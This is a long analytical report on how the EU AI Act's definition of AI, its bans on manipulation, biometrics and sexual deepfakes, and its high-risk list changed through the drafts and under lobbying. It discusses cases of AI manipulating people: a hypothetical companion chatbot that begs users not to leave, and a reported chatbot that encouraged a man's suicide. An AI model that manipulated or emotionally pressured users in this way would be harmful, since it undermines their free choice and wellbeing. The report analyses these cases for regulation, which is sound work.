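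The central question in the dispute is where the weights come from. An analyst usually chooses which facts to include, but a computer calculates the weights, here 0.8 and 2.5. It starts from past loans, each marked as repaid or defaulted, and adjusts the weights step by step until the recorded outcomes are as probable as the formula can make them. This is an optimisation problem, which may be why the Commission classified the method as it did. It also meets the same guidelines' definition of supervised learning, in which a system learns from labelled examples and applies the result to new cases.

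The reason given in paragraph 42 conflicts with the Commission's own guidelines, which define basic data processing as work on fixed, human-programmed rules, without learning or modelling at any stage. A fitted credit model doesn't meet that definition, because it has learned its weights from data. It is a fixed formula after fitting, but so is a frozen neural network, which nobody proposes to exclude from the definition of an AI system.

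The paragraph is also grammatically ambiguous. It may exclude regression itself, or only systems that speed up or approximate regression. The banks take the first view. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties' *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) takes the second and concludes that logistic regression remains within the definition. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the meaning of the Act.

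Banks have a better argument than the Commission's. The German Banking Industry Committee points out that anyone can read the effect of each variable from its weight and reproduce every score. Banks already have their models independently reviewed and regularly tested against actual results. The European Central Bank (2026), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, agrees that these models lack the "black-box" character that the Act's stricter duties mainly address. In March 2026 it recommended expressly excluding them from the high-risk category when banks use them on their own for credit scoring.

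Readable weights make a model easier to check, but its data can still be unfair. If a bank's past records under-represent people with short credit histories, the fitted weights may work badly for them, and the Act's duty to use representative data addresses this problem. The Act also lists credit scoring as high-risk because of how a refusal affects a person, whichever method produced it. If the exclusion holds, a bank using the formula above will have no high-risk duties, but a competitor making the same decisions with a neural network will have them.

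Even supporters of an exclusion limit it to standalone regression. The German committee accepts that the same formula can be part of an AI system if other software automatically generates the variables or keeps retraining the model. Somebody then has to decide where one system ends and the next begins, and DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) reports that financial firms still struggle to do so. Bryson expected a narrow definition to produce this sort of argument.

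The exclusion has survived so far, but the industry does not treat it as secure. In April 2026 the German committee wrote of "indications" that the AI Office might be reconsidering it. That month AAE (2026), the European actuaries' association, argued that the guidelines already exclude generalised linear models, a family of methods, including logistic regression, that insurers use widely. DAV (2026), its German counterpart, wrote in June that "considerable scope for interpretation remains". The Luxembourg bankers' association ABBL wants the exclusion in the Act itself, since the Digital Omnibus on AI left the definition unchanged. The Commission's draft high-risk guidelines of May 2026 only refer readers to the 2025 text. In July AFME added that if regression does count as AI, it should at least not count as high-risk. That would be the more candid solution, because it would openly exempt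 a particular use and leave the general definition alone.

### OECD alignment or lobbying

Alignment with the OECD definition explains most of Article 3(1). Governments had their own reasons to want it, since a shared definition makes trade and cooperation on standards easier, and Parliament's industry committee had also recommended it. Companies asked for the same thing, so the wording cannot show whether their requests or the governments' reasons mattered more. The evidence therefore stays on the lowest step, a match between what companies requested and what the article says. The same applies to the American non-paper, despite its privileged route to officials, because the Council had begun narrowing the definition before the United States asked for this.

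The OECD's wording cannot explain why the guidelines exclude logistic regression. That wording was already law in December 2024, when the Commission told national representatives that it considered the technique to be AI, as Bertuzzi (2024) reported for the regulatory news service MLex in *Inside the financial sector's uphill battle to escape the EU's AI Act*. On 5 February 2025, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Financial sector sees last-minute disagreements over EU's definition of AI system* that a disagreement between Commission departments over this one method had held up the guidelines. The guidelines came out the next day with the method excluded, "as requested by the financial sectors, most notably banks", according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *AI developers, users see guidelines on EU's definition of AI system*.

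Leaseurope, one of the seven associations behind the 2024 statement, claims that it and others "successfully contributed to shifting the Commission's position toward a narrower interpretation". A trade association has an obvious motive to tell its members that its lobbying worked, but the claim fits the sequence of events.

The best alternative explanation is that financial supervisors persuaded the Commission. The associations' statement of January 2024 cited the European Central Bank and the European Banking Authority as regarding simple statistical models as low-risk, and a department responsible for finance could have relied on those opinions without being lobbied by banks. The guidelines' appeal to long-established use resembles the associations' point that lenders have used these techniques "for decades", but any defender of regression would have made that point, and no published minutes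 or copied sentence connect paragraph 42 to a particular submission. The case therefore belongs on the middle step, match with timing or access. The departments' correspondence from the first week of February 2025 could move it to a higher step, or show that the supervisors persuaded the Commission.

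## The ban on manipulative AI

Article 5 begins with two bans on manipulation. Point (a) covers manipulative techniques whoever the target is, and point (b) covers the exploitation of particular weaknesses, such as a child's age. The Commission cut these bans back sharply before it published its proposal in April 2021, and the Council and Parliament then widened them again, whereas the definition of an AI system mostly narrowed over successive drafts.

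### Five wordings of the general ban

According to Digital Watch's *EU draft regulation on AI leaked online* (2021), the ban in the leaked draft of January 2021 covered any AI system "designed or used" to manipulate what people do, think or decide. The law firm Hogan Lovells writes in *AI & Algorithms (Part 2)* (2021) that the manipulation had to work through "choice architectures or other elements of a user interface". A choice architecture is the way a designer arranges options, for example by ticking a box in advance or hiding the button that cancels a subscription. People had to act or decide to their own detriment, but the draft did not require any particular kind of harm. Hogan Lovells thought the ban could affect many kinds of companies that operate online.

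The official proposal, published a week after the leak, banned only "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness". The techniques had to be used "in order to" distort behaviour, and they had to cause, or be likely to cause, physical or psychological harm. The Commission gave the example of an inaudible sound in lorry cabs that pushes drivers to drive for longer than is safe, with AI finding the most effective frequency. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius wrote that the Commission's examples "border on the fantastical".

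| Text | Technique | Intent or effect | Impairment of choice | Kind of harm | Degree of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked draft, January 2021 | Choice architecture or other interface elements | Either ("designed or used") | Manipulation of behaviour, opinions or decisions | Any "detriment" to the person | No minimum |
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | Subliminal | Intent | Material distortion of behaviour | Physical or psychological, to a person | No minimum |
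| Council general approach, December 2022 | Subliminal | Either | Material distortion of behaviour | Physical or psychological, to a person | No minimum |
| Parliament's position, June 2023 | Subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive | Either | Material distortion that appreciably impairs an informed decision and changes it | Any, to a person or group | "Significant" |
| AI Act, June 2024 | As in Parliament's position | Either | As in Parliament's position | Any, to a person or group | "Significant" |

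Parliament made the largest change. Its wording, quoted in *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), covered techniques that people can see and hear, and no longer limited the ban to physical and psychological harm. Algolia's *Article 5*, an unofficial copy of the provisional agreement, shows that the negotiators kept nearly all of this. The final recital, on the European Commission's *Recital 29* page, mentions financial interests alongside physical and psychological health.

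Parliament also narrowed the ban by requiring both that the harm be significant and that the person have taken a decision they would not otherwise have taken.

Suppose an AI sales agent falsely tells a pensioner that an offer ends in five minutes, and she buys a €40 subscription she does not want. The leaked draft would probably have covered this. The April 2021 and Council texts would not have, because she was aware of the claim and lost only money. Under the final Act, the false deadline is a deceptive technique and a financial loss can count as harm, but a loss of €40 is unlikely to count as significant harm. If the agent deceived her into handing over her savings, the ban would probably apply.

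### The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities

The leaked draft's companion ban was also broad. It covered AI that "exploits information or prediction about a person or group of persons" to target their vulnerabilities, according to *Draft EU AI Regulation Would Ban Social Scoring, Limit 'High-Risk' Uses* (2021), a notice from the American privacy group EPIC. Advertising systems that predict when someone is anxious or short of money come close to doing this. In April the Commission replaced the general reference to vulnerabilities with a short list of specific ones.

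| Text | Whose vulnerability | Intent or effect | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked draft, January 2021 | Any person or group, through information or predictions about them | Deliberate targeting | Any detriment |
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | A group, because of age or physical or mental disability | Intent | Physical or psychological |
| Council general approach, December 2022 | A group, because of age, disability or a specific social or economic situation | Either | Physical or psychological |
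| Parliament's position, June 2023 | A person or group, including known or predicted personality traits | Either | Significant, of any kind |
| AI Act, June 2024 | A person or group, because of age, disability or a specific social or economic situation | Either | Significant, of any kind |

The Council was the first to add socio-economic situation to the vulnerabilities that AI may not exploit, and to extend the bans on manipulation and exploitation to unintended effects. Slovenia's presidency added the socio-economic category in November 2021, more than 18 months before Parliament voted. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, credits Parliament with both changes.

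Negotiators dropped Parliament's addition of personality traits during the trilogue. The addition would have mattered most for personalised advertising. A system that infers that someone is impulsive and times its offers accordingly exploits a predicted trait, but that person may not be young, disabled or poor. Under the final Act, such a case can fall only under point (a), which requires a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique.

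### Objections to the 2021 wording

The word "subliminal" excluded most of what people ordinarily call manipulation. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2022), a paper by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, cites research that a stimulus is subliminal only if it lasts less than 50 milliseconds. In the paper's example, an AI system infers from sensors on a water bottle that somebody is thirsty and immediately shows them an advert for a soft drink. The person may not know why the advert appeared, but the technique is not subliminal because they can see the advert.

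*Strengthening the EU AI Act* argues for a broad definition of "subliminal" because people can be aware of a stimulus and still be influenced by it. That definition would have covered the soft drink advert, but it would have stretched the word well beyond its usual meaning. Parliament's approach of adding other techniques to the article was clearer.

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius objected most to the harm condition. Harm often builds up gradually, without any single event serious enough to prove a breach. They compared the draft unfavourably with domestic abuse law, which increasingly looks at patterns of control over time. The draft also required harm to an individual, which left out damage to a group or an election. A recital ruled out intention where the distortion of people's behaviour came from factors outside the provider's control. They read this as exempting discriminatory ratings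 on dating apps, which result partly from other users' behaviour.

The intent condition made proof even harder. Few sellers would admit that they built a system to distort behaviour, and they could sell a general-purpose tool and leave the customer to configure it. An older EU law, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, also already banned business practices that materially distort consumers' economic decisions. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius concluded that the new bans "may have little practical impact". They pointed to Canadian privacy law, which is based on what a reasonable person would consider appropriate, as an alternative to a harm test.

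There is a good case for some kind of threshold. CIPL (2021), a data policy think tank funded by a law firm and 80 companies, argued that vague terms could deter firms from beneficial uses, because the penalties and damage to reputation from selling a banned system are so severe. The leaked draft set no lower limit on "detriment", so a streaming service might have broken the law by automatically playing the next episode and depriving a viewer of an hour's sleep.

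The April 2021 text set the wrong threshold, however. Its ban could cover a hidden signal that caused mild distress, but not a visible lie that cost a pensioner their savings. Requiring significant harm of any kind is a better test because it depends on how badly someone was hurt.

### Who asked for the changes

Nothing in the published record links a company, trade association or government to the narrowing between January and April 2021. The public submissions on this article came in July and August, after the Commission had made the change, and the draft leaked only seven days before the official proposal. Online companies had an obvious interest in removing the words about user interfaces. But outsiders could have influenced the change only if they had early access to the draft or lobbied the officials writing it in general terms, and no released minutes record either on this provision.

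The Commission's own explanation, which the Future of Life Institute quotes from the proposal, was that data protection, consumer and digital services law could cover other manipulative practices affecting adults. The Commission had proposed the Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, only a few months earlier. Avoiding overlap is therefore a plausible reason for the cut, though it doesn't explain why the Commission chose a word as narrow as "subliminal". The case doesn't reach even the lowest step of the scale, because no earlier request matches the cut.

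The requests for a wider ban are much better documented. The Future of Life Institute's paper lists submissions from August 2021:

- The consumer federation BEUC wanted economic and societal harm included, and wanted the words "in order to" removed because they required proof of intent.
- European Digital Rights pointed out that many uses of AI affect groups. It also joined Amnesty International in criticising the short list of vulnerabilities.
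- EPIC wanted the ban to cover any manipulative technique. In its submission, EPIC (2021) went through the conditions one by one to show how severely they limited the subliminal ban.

The institute itself asked in January 2022 for the removal of "subliminal" and the addition of societal harm. These groups got much of what they wanted, more than they got on the definition of an AI system. Slovenia's text added socio-economic vulnerability about three months after the submissions. That change only just reaches the middle step, match with timing or access, because the groups had written to the Commission and governments may have reached the same idea without them. Parliament's additions came much later and count only as a match. Article 5 still does not mention societal harm, although its reference to harm to a "group of persons" partly covers it.

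Companies also criticised the 2021 text, but their requests were less specific. Facebook and Google both complained that "subliminal technique" was unclear, which legislators could address by either widening or narrowing the ban. CIPL wanted narrower terms and said the ban might accidentally cover activities such as marketing and advertising. The law firm Pinsent Masons told banks, insurers and fintech companies in 2021 that the proposals could affect how they influence customers' decisions.

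The adopted recital comes close to what CIPL wanted, stating that common and legitimate commercial practices, for example in advertising, are not in themselves harmful manipulation if they comply with the law. The similarity alone does not show that CIPL influenced the text. The recital also does not protect advertising that breaks consumer or data protection law.

No published request explains why personality traits were removed from point (b). Meta's table of suggested wording from the trilogue is the best place to look for an explanation. Corporate Europe Observatory reports Meta's objections on copyright and environmental reporting but mentions no request on manipulation or targeted advertising. This omission is weak evidence that Meta made no such request, because the observatory wrote mainly about foundation models and high-risk systems.

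The manipulation bans do not seem to have been a major point of conflict by late November 2023. In the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note of 24 November, the presidency listed the disputed prohibitions for the last trilogue as biometrics, emotion recognition, predictive policing and the scraping of facial images, but not manipulation. Governments were defending the powers of their police forces and presumably gave up little by compromising on manipulation.

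### Persuasion and manipulation in the 2025 guidelines

The Commission published guidelines on the prohibited practices in February 2025. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties wanted behavioural advertising treated as a breach. Its *Submission on the Prohibitions under the EU AI Act* describes advertising codes that label people by depression, gambling or personal debt, and argues that such systems have already distorted behaviour and harmed people.

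The Commission did not go that far. As the Future of Privacy Forum explains, the Commission's guidelines treat persuasion as lawful if it is transparent and respects people's autonomy. An advert may appeal to emotions as long as its information is accurate. A technique becomes manipulative when it exploits cognitive biases, psychological weaknesses or a person's situation so strongly that it undermines free choice. A music service may detect that a listener is sad and suggest matching songs, as long as it avoids exposing them to too many depressing ones. But using an algorithm to find people in poor postcodes and show them adverts for predatory loans can breach point (b).

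The Regulatory Review notes that legitimate hard bargaining is not always easy to distinguish from deceptive manipulation. An authority must establish that the AI system used one of the listed techniques, that this materially distorted behaviour, and that significant harm followed or was reasonably likely. The guidelines also require a plausible causal link between these elements. When judging whether harm is significant, authorities should consider its severity, scale and duration, whether it is reversible, how it accumulates and how vulnerable the affected people are.

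In its guidelines, the Commission interprets "purposefully manipulative" broadly, looking at what a technique can do rather than whether anyone meant to manipulate. A system can therefore breach the ban even if its provider intended no harm, unless the effect was incidental and the provider had taken suitable precautions. A chatbot that invents facts is not deceptive in this sense if its provider has warned users that this can happen.

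Transparency and compliance with other laws count in a company's favour, which may be too generous. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, points to evidence that people can become attached to a chatbot even when they know what it is, and that labelling it as AI may deepen their trust. A label helps against deception about whether the speaker is human but does much less against emotional pressure.

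Both bans have applied since February 2025, but there appears to be no published decision under either yet. It is still unknown how much evidence of harm an authority or court would demand.

### A companion chatbot that discourages users from leaving

A hypothetical companion app charges a monthly fee. Whenever a user says goodbye, the chatbot replies that it will be lonely and begs for a few more minutes. The company kept these messages because they lengthened conversations in its tests. A label on the screen identifies the chatbot as AI.

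The leaked draft would probably have banned the app. Its messages are arguably part of the user interface, they steer a decision, and lost sleep or an unwanted renewal would count as a detriment.

The April 2021 proposal would not, in most cases, have banned an AI product whose messages exploit users' loneliness. Users read every word, so the messages are not subliminal, and the proposal did not list loneliness as a vulnerability. Article 5(1)(b) might have covered a version for ten-year-olds, but only with proof that the company set out to exploit their age and that physical or psychological harm was likely. The Council's text removed the need to prove that aim, but it still would not have covered a lonely adult unless the company exploited a disability or the person's social or economic situation.

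Under Parliament's text, the app faced a real risk of being banned. Playing on guilt can be a manipulative technique even when the user sees it happening, and the company's own tests would help to show that it kept users from leaving. Point (b) might also have applied if the chatbot detected emotionally dependent users and pressed them harder, because a tendency to dependence is arguably a predicted personality trait.

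The final Act keeps the first of these possibilities and largely rules out the second. For most adults, the case would depend on significant harm under point (a). Ten extra minutes of chat would not be enough, but a year of such messages might isolate someone or worsen their depression, and the guidelines allow authorities to consider harm that accumulates. Krook still doubts that the ban will prevent this, because the damage comes from a long series of seemingly insignificant conversations.

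Krook also describes more serious cases, including a Belgian man whom a chatbot encouraged to kill himself. The harm in that case is beyond dispute, but an authority would still have to show what the chatbot contributed to it, and people who depend on a companion app may have been unwell before they installed it. The authority would have a better chance against a service aimed at children, because their age brings them within point (b) and the guidelines treat some risks as unacceptable for children that might be acceptable for adults.

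## Bans on biometric surveillance, emotion recognition and sexual deepfakes

Most of the other bans in Article 5 concern what police, employers and schools may do with people's faces, voices and personal records. The argument over these bans began in the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, before there was a draft law. The Commission set up the group in 2018 to write non-binding ethics guidelines, which came out in April 2019.

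### The expert group's red lines

In *No red lines*, Klöver and Fanta counted 23 of the group's 52 members as coming from companies such as Nokia, Google, Airbus and IBM. Including lobby associations raised their count to 26, half the group. Only four members were experts in ethics.

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, were responsible for defining "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. After several workshops, their list included the scoring of citizens, automated identification of people by their faces, AI that conceals that it is AI, and research on autonomous weapons. According to Metzinger, industry members then pressed the group to delete the term "red lines" from the whole document. The published guidelines instead describe "tensions" between principles, which developers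 should weigh and document.

Metzinger had already made this complaint three weeks before publication, writing in slides for an event at the European Parliament that there were "no non-negotiable Red Lines any more" (Metzinger, 2019). Ursula Pachl of the consumer federation BEUC, also a member of the group, gave a similar account and named Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the technology lobby DIGITALEUROPE, as the person who had the term removed. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström had worked with Metzinger on passages that the group left out, and *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (Haggstrom, 2019) expresses his disappointment.

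Bonefeld-Dahl declined to answer Klöver and Fanta. In her public statement, in DIGITALEUROPE's *AI Ethics guidelines* (2019), she praised the guidelines as a "breakthrough" by a very diverse group and did not mention red lines. Metzinger, in an article excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, called them a compromise he was not proud of, but also the best in the world on the subject. Industry was not behind every deletion. A section on long-term risks, such as AI that becomes conscious or escapes human control, was removed after two academics, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, threatened to leave the group over it.

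The testimony of two members and industry's seats in the group put the case on the middle step, "match with timing or access". Drafts showing who deleted which words could move it higher. The effect on the law was small in any case. If industry hoped to keep bans out of EU law altogether, it had failed within two years, when the Commission's 2021 proposal included bans on social scoring and some facial recognition. The proposal also required that users be told when they are dealing with a chatbot.

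### Three practices in four texts

Remote biometric identification means recognising people at a distance, usually by comparing their faces with a database. Emotion recognition infers feelings from a face, voice or other bodily signal. Predictive policing uses software to estimate who will commit a crime, or where.

| Text | Live facial recognition in public | Emotion recognition | Predictive policing |
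|---|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | Banned for police, with three exceptions | Duty to inform people; high-risk for police and border authorities | High-risk |
| Council general approach, December 2022 | Banned for police, with wider exceptions | As in the proposal | High-risk |
| Parliament's position, June 2023 | Banned for everyone | Banned in policing, border management, workplaces and education | Banned |
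| AI Act, June 2024 | Banned for police, with three exceptions | Banned in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons | Banned if based solely on profiling or personality traits |

The Council kept the Commission's basic ban on live identification but loosened it. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Council's general approach on the AI Act* excerpts an analysis by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, whose sources traced Germany's demands for looser rules to its interior ministry.

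Parliament, by contrast, voted to ban live identification by anyone in public places, as well as identification from recordings. The only exception for recordings, according to Pingen (2023) in *EP's Amendments to the AI Act*, was the prosecution of serious crimes with a judge's authorisation. The digital rights group CDT says Parliament also added bans on scraping social media or CCTV footage in bulk to build facial recognition databases, and on biometric categorisation, which sorts people by sensitive traits such as race or religion. Agence Europe's *AI Act, MEPs adopt their position* reports that members adopted the whole position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, after rejecting amendments on biometric identification from the centre-right EPP group.

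Reclaim Your Face, a coalition of 76 non-profit organisations, met members of the European Parliament from several political groups in November 2022 to press for a complete ban. Biometric Update's *Newest leak of EU's AI Act doesn't satisfy naysayers on biometric surveillance* quotes Patrick Breyer, a German Pirate Party member, as writing that because the Council had such a different stance, "we need to be very comprehensive in the ban we propose". For some members, at least, Parliament's text was partly a negotiating position, so comparing the final Act only with that text exaggerates what campaigners lost. The Act is stricter than the 2021 proposal on all three practices.

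### The limits, and which governments wanted them

Much of the evidence on the final bargaining comes from *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann, 2025), an investigation for the journalists' group Investigate Europe. It analyses more than 100 documents from closed meetings of the member states' ambassadors. The documents fill part of the gap in the Council's lobbying record, although they show what governments wanted but not who had lobbied them beforehand.

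Under the Act, a system works in "real time" if it captures, compares and identifies faces without significant delay. Police cannot escape the ban by waiting a minute, because short delays still count as real time, but the Act does not specify how long a significant delay is. Officers who film a demonstration and run the footage through the same software the next day are using "post" identification, which is high-risk but legal. The ban applies only to law enforcement. A supermarket that scans customers' faces for known shoplifters, for itself rather than for the police, does not breach the ban, though data protection law may still prohibit the scanning. Parliament's text would have banned the supermarket's system too.

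A "publicly accessible" space is any physical place open to an undetermined number of people, including shops and ticketed stadiums. A recital excludes prisons and border control, which is close to the explicit exclusion for prisons and border zones that Greece's ambassador demanded in late November 2023.

Police may use live identification in three situations: to search for missing people and for victims of crimes such as abduction, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in listed serious crimes. A court or an independent authority must approve each use, although in an emergency police can start first and apply within 24 hours. At the November meeting, France, Italy, Cyprus, Estonia, Latvia, Bulgaria and Hungary wanted a longer list of crimes but did not get one. The final list has 16 entries, while the Commission's proposal used the 32 categories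 of the European arrest warrant.

Governments had more success limiting the ban on emotion recognition. On 29 November 2023 Denmark's ambassador argued that it should apply only where there was a risk of discrimination, and the Netherlands, Portugal and Slovakia took similar positions. All four were critical of extending the bans to law enforcement. The adopted ban covers only workplaces and education. A call centre may not use software to detect whether its staff sound irritated, but it may use the same software on its customers if it tells them. Maggiore and colleagues write that shops can no longer track customers to analyse their buying intentions, but the emotion recognition ban does not protect customers. They also thought it unclear whether the ban covered job applicants. Two weeks later, the Commission's guidelines settled this by including recruitment.

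The negotiations over predictive policing also ended in a compromise. Spain's ambassador called it "an important tool" in October 2023, when Spain held the Council presidency and was negotiating on behalf of the governments. A month later, Ireland, Czechia and Finland argued against a complete ban. The compromise depends largely on the word "solely". Police may not use a program that predicts whether someone will offend solely from their age, address and personality, but they may use one that helps an officer assess a suspect against whom there is already objective evidence. Maps that predict burglaries by neighbourhood generally fall outside the ban because they do not assess individuals.

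On biometric categorisation, France said in a paper of 24 November 2023 that it wanted police to still be able to search for people by signs of a religious or political belief, "such as the wearing of a badge", if they were involved in violent extremism or posed a terrorist risk. The Act bans systems that infer such beliefs from biometric data, with an exception for labelling or filtering lawfully acquired images and for sorting biometric data in law enforcement. Maggiore and colleagues read this exception as leaving police free to use such systems on anyone, but the wording does not require that reading. The ban might never have covered France's example, because a badge is not a bodily characteristic.

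The national security exclusion is potentially the widest, because it removes a system from the whole Act. The Commission's proposal excluded only military uses, and the Council added defence and national security. On 18 November 2022, France's representative told the other ambassadors that the exclusion "must be maintained at all costs". Italy, Hungary, Romania, Sweden, Czechia, Lithuania, Finland and Bulgaria supported France at a later meeting. A source on Parliament's side told the reporters that "this battle was one of the toughest and we lost it".

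The exclusion covers private contractors as well as state agencies, but only where the purpose is exclusively military, defence or national security. A police force that buys cameras for counter-terrorism and then uses them to catch burglars is subject to the Act. Other law still applies too. Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, points to judgments of the EU's Court of Justice from 2020 and 2022 that kept private companies under EU law even when they held data for national security. Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital rights lawyer, adds that an exception in the AI Act does not make a practice legal, since national constitutions also protect fundamental rights. This is a fair correction to the claim that police can now "freely" target climate protests. Constitutional protection helps less in countries where the courts are slow or weak, because remedies usually come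 after the surveillance.

### What companies asked for

Snap, the maker of Snapchat, protested to the Commission against classifying biometric categorisation as high-risk, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. Its complaint was about paperwork and testing. The requests on record from companies do not address what police may do.

Biometric Update's *Czech presidency hopes to shape AI Act, delist biometric categorization as high-risk* reports that a Council draft of July 2022 took biometric categorisation off the high-risk list. No evidence links the change to Snap. The final Act bans some categorisation by sensitive traits and puts the rest back on the high-risk list.

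Another passage, in a recital, suits Snap better. Under this recital, photo filters on social networks, which analyse facial features so that users can alter their pictures, can fall outside the definition of biometric categorisation because they are a minor part of another service. Such filters are one of Snapchat's best-known features. However, no published request from Snap contains the wording, and any social network would have wanted it, so this remains only a match, the lowest level of evidence.

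### The 2026 ban on sexual deepfakes

Within a few days in early 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's platform X, created millions of sexualised images of real people without their consent. Köver (2026), in *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie*, says this is why tackling such images became a central aim of negotiations on the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package meant to lighten the AI Act. The Commission and regulators in Britain and Ireland opened investigations into AI-generated sexualised images, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

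Spain proposed a new ban in the Council. In written comments from late February, Belgium, Ireland and Slovenia supported it, though Ireland asked for careful drafting and Slovenia warned against duplicating existing law (Council of the EU, *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text*, 2026). Finland objected that new prohibitions would delay the package. The Council nevertheless included a ban in its position of 13 March, Parliament followed later that month, and the two agreed on a text on 7 May. The ban applies from 2 December 2026.

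The text adopted by the European Parliament and Council adds two points to Article 5. Point (ba) covers AI that generates or manipulates realistic images, video, audio or similar material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexually explicit activities, without their "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". Point (bb) covers child sexual abuse material, including wholly synthetic material, with an exception for lawful work such as police investigations and safety testing.

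A provider can breach either ban in two ways. The first is to sell a system intended to produce the banned material, such as an app that removes clothes from photographs. The second is to sell a general image generator that lacks adequate safeguards and predictably produces such material without major technical changes. Filters, refusal training and systems for reporting abuse can all count as safeguards. They need not be perfect, but they must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. The provider must also correct misuse once it learns of it.

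A deployer breaches the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making such material. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes people acting privately, so a teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate at home presumably falls under criminal law instead.

The safeguards test resembles a request from AlgorithmWatch. In April, *Addition to the AI Act* (Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann, 2026) supported the ban but proposed limiting it to systems without adequate safeguards, since no provider can rule out every way of circumventing its safeguards. The paper acknowledged that Parliament's and the Council's drafts already contained some of the wording it favoured, so the similarity is weak evidence of influence.

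### The dispute over "identifiable" persons

Several critics object to the condition that the person shown be identifiable. Soares (2026), in *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers, but Enforcement Remains Unclear*, explains that the term comes from data protection law, where a face, name, online identifier or other distinguishing feature can be enough to identify someone. Belén Luna Sanz, a women's and digital rights advocate, told Soares that the condition sets a "significantly higher threshold" for protecting victims. Ana Ornelas of the European Sex Workers' Rights Alliance expects it to create loopholes in enforcement. *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by the campaign network European Digital Rights (EDRi), Amnesty International, AlgorithmWatch and others, argues that the real issue for adult victims is consent.

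Some limit is necessary, because an invented person cannot give or refuse consent. But the word "real", which AlgorithmWatch used in April, would have been enough to exclude invented people. The difference matters when someone uploads a woman's photograph to an app and crops out her face. She is a real person and may recognise herself, yet she might have to prove that others could identify her. The ban on child sexual abuse material has no such condition.

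The list of body parts probably excludes more cases than the word "identifiable" does. The recitals exempt partly nude pictures that reveal no intimate parts and show no sexual activity. Soares mentions AI images of Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, in lingerie, which would fall outside the ban if they revealed none of the listed parts. Silvia Semenzin, who studies digital violence, gives the example of AI images of Muslim women without their hijabs. The women may experience this as a serious violation, but the Act does not treat such images as intimate material.

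European Digital Rights also objects to how legislators introduced the ban, because Article 112 of the Act already provides for a yearly review of prohibited practices, with time for consultation. It accuses them of using a popular ban to make a deregulatory package look protective. The ban's quick passage also left enforcement problems. In June 2026 only eight member states had designated an authority to supervise the market, and the Luxembourg regulator Sadia Berdaï told Soares that her office could not enforce the Act until parliament passed a national law.

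### Governments, companies and public outrage

Pressure from governments explains most of the exceptions for police. The minutes record their requests, and the same governments could vote on the text. Several also had their own interest in using these technologies. France had passed a law allowing AI video surveillance at the Paris Olympics, and Spain and the Netherlands were the only EU countries that admitted using predictive policing. Statewatch's *Cop out* reports Czech interest in predicting crime and German interest in face recognition. The national security exclusion and the omission of police from the emotion recognition ban are therefore supported by the strongest kind of evidence, a paper trail. France's own influence is harder to establish, because it asked for the exclusion to be "maintained", so the wording was already in the Council's draft, and at least eight other governments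 backed it.

No published document shows a company asking for these exceptions, but firms that sell surveillance software stood to gain from them. France made a commercial argument on 15 November 2023, when its delegation warned that companies might move to places "where fundamental rights did not play a role" if the EU did not permit wider use. The minutes do not show whether a company had suggested this argument to France.

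Public outrage best explains the timing of the deepfake ban, since the Commission's November 2025 proposal did not include it and Spain raised it within weeks of the Grok scandal. The ban also met little resistance. Markéta Gregorová, one of Parliament's negotiators, said that most AI providers already had safeguards and would face minimal costs. Emotion recognition by police and border guards remains legal, although European Digital Rights wanted legislators to ban it too. That ban would have needed votes from the governments that stood to lose the tool.

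## The list of high-risk uses

In its White Paper of February 2020, the Commission proposed classifying an AI system as high-risk if it was used in a risky sector, such as healthcare, transport or energy, and in a way likely to cause significant harm. Hospital software that recommends treatments could meet both conditions, while hospital software that books appointments would normally meet only the first. The Commission would treat remote biometric identification as high-risk in every sector, along with recruitment and other uses affecting workers' rights.

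The 2021 proposal replaced this two-part test with a list, Annex III. A provider could look up its product's intended purpose instead of judging how risky a whole sector was. This made the law more predictable, but it also gave each industry a specific entry to contest. An insurer unhappy with the test would have had to challenge a rule that also applied to hospitals and power grids. With a list, it needs only one entry removed, which legislators can do without changing anyone else's duties. A list also leaves a harmful use outside the high-risk rules until somebody thinks of adding it.

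Governments also objected to parts of the list. Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) collects comments on the proposal from 17 member states, some partly blacked out. Austria said that classing software that checks travel documents as high-risk was a "red line". It also objected to the entry on crime analytics and described a system its police used against burglary. Estonia asked what risk a deepfake detector posed, and Belgium argued that such detectors can outperform human experts. According to the Council of the EU, the general approach of December 2022 dropped all three entries. None of them returned in the final Act. No entry in the 2021 proposal that mainly affected private companies was dropped in this way.

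The table follows three other entries, which had very different outcomes.

| Text | Insurance | Recommender systems | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | Not listed | Not listed | Recruitment, promotion, dismissal, monitoring and all task allocation |
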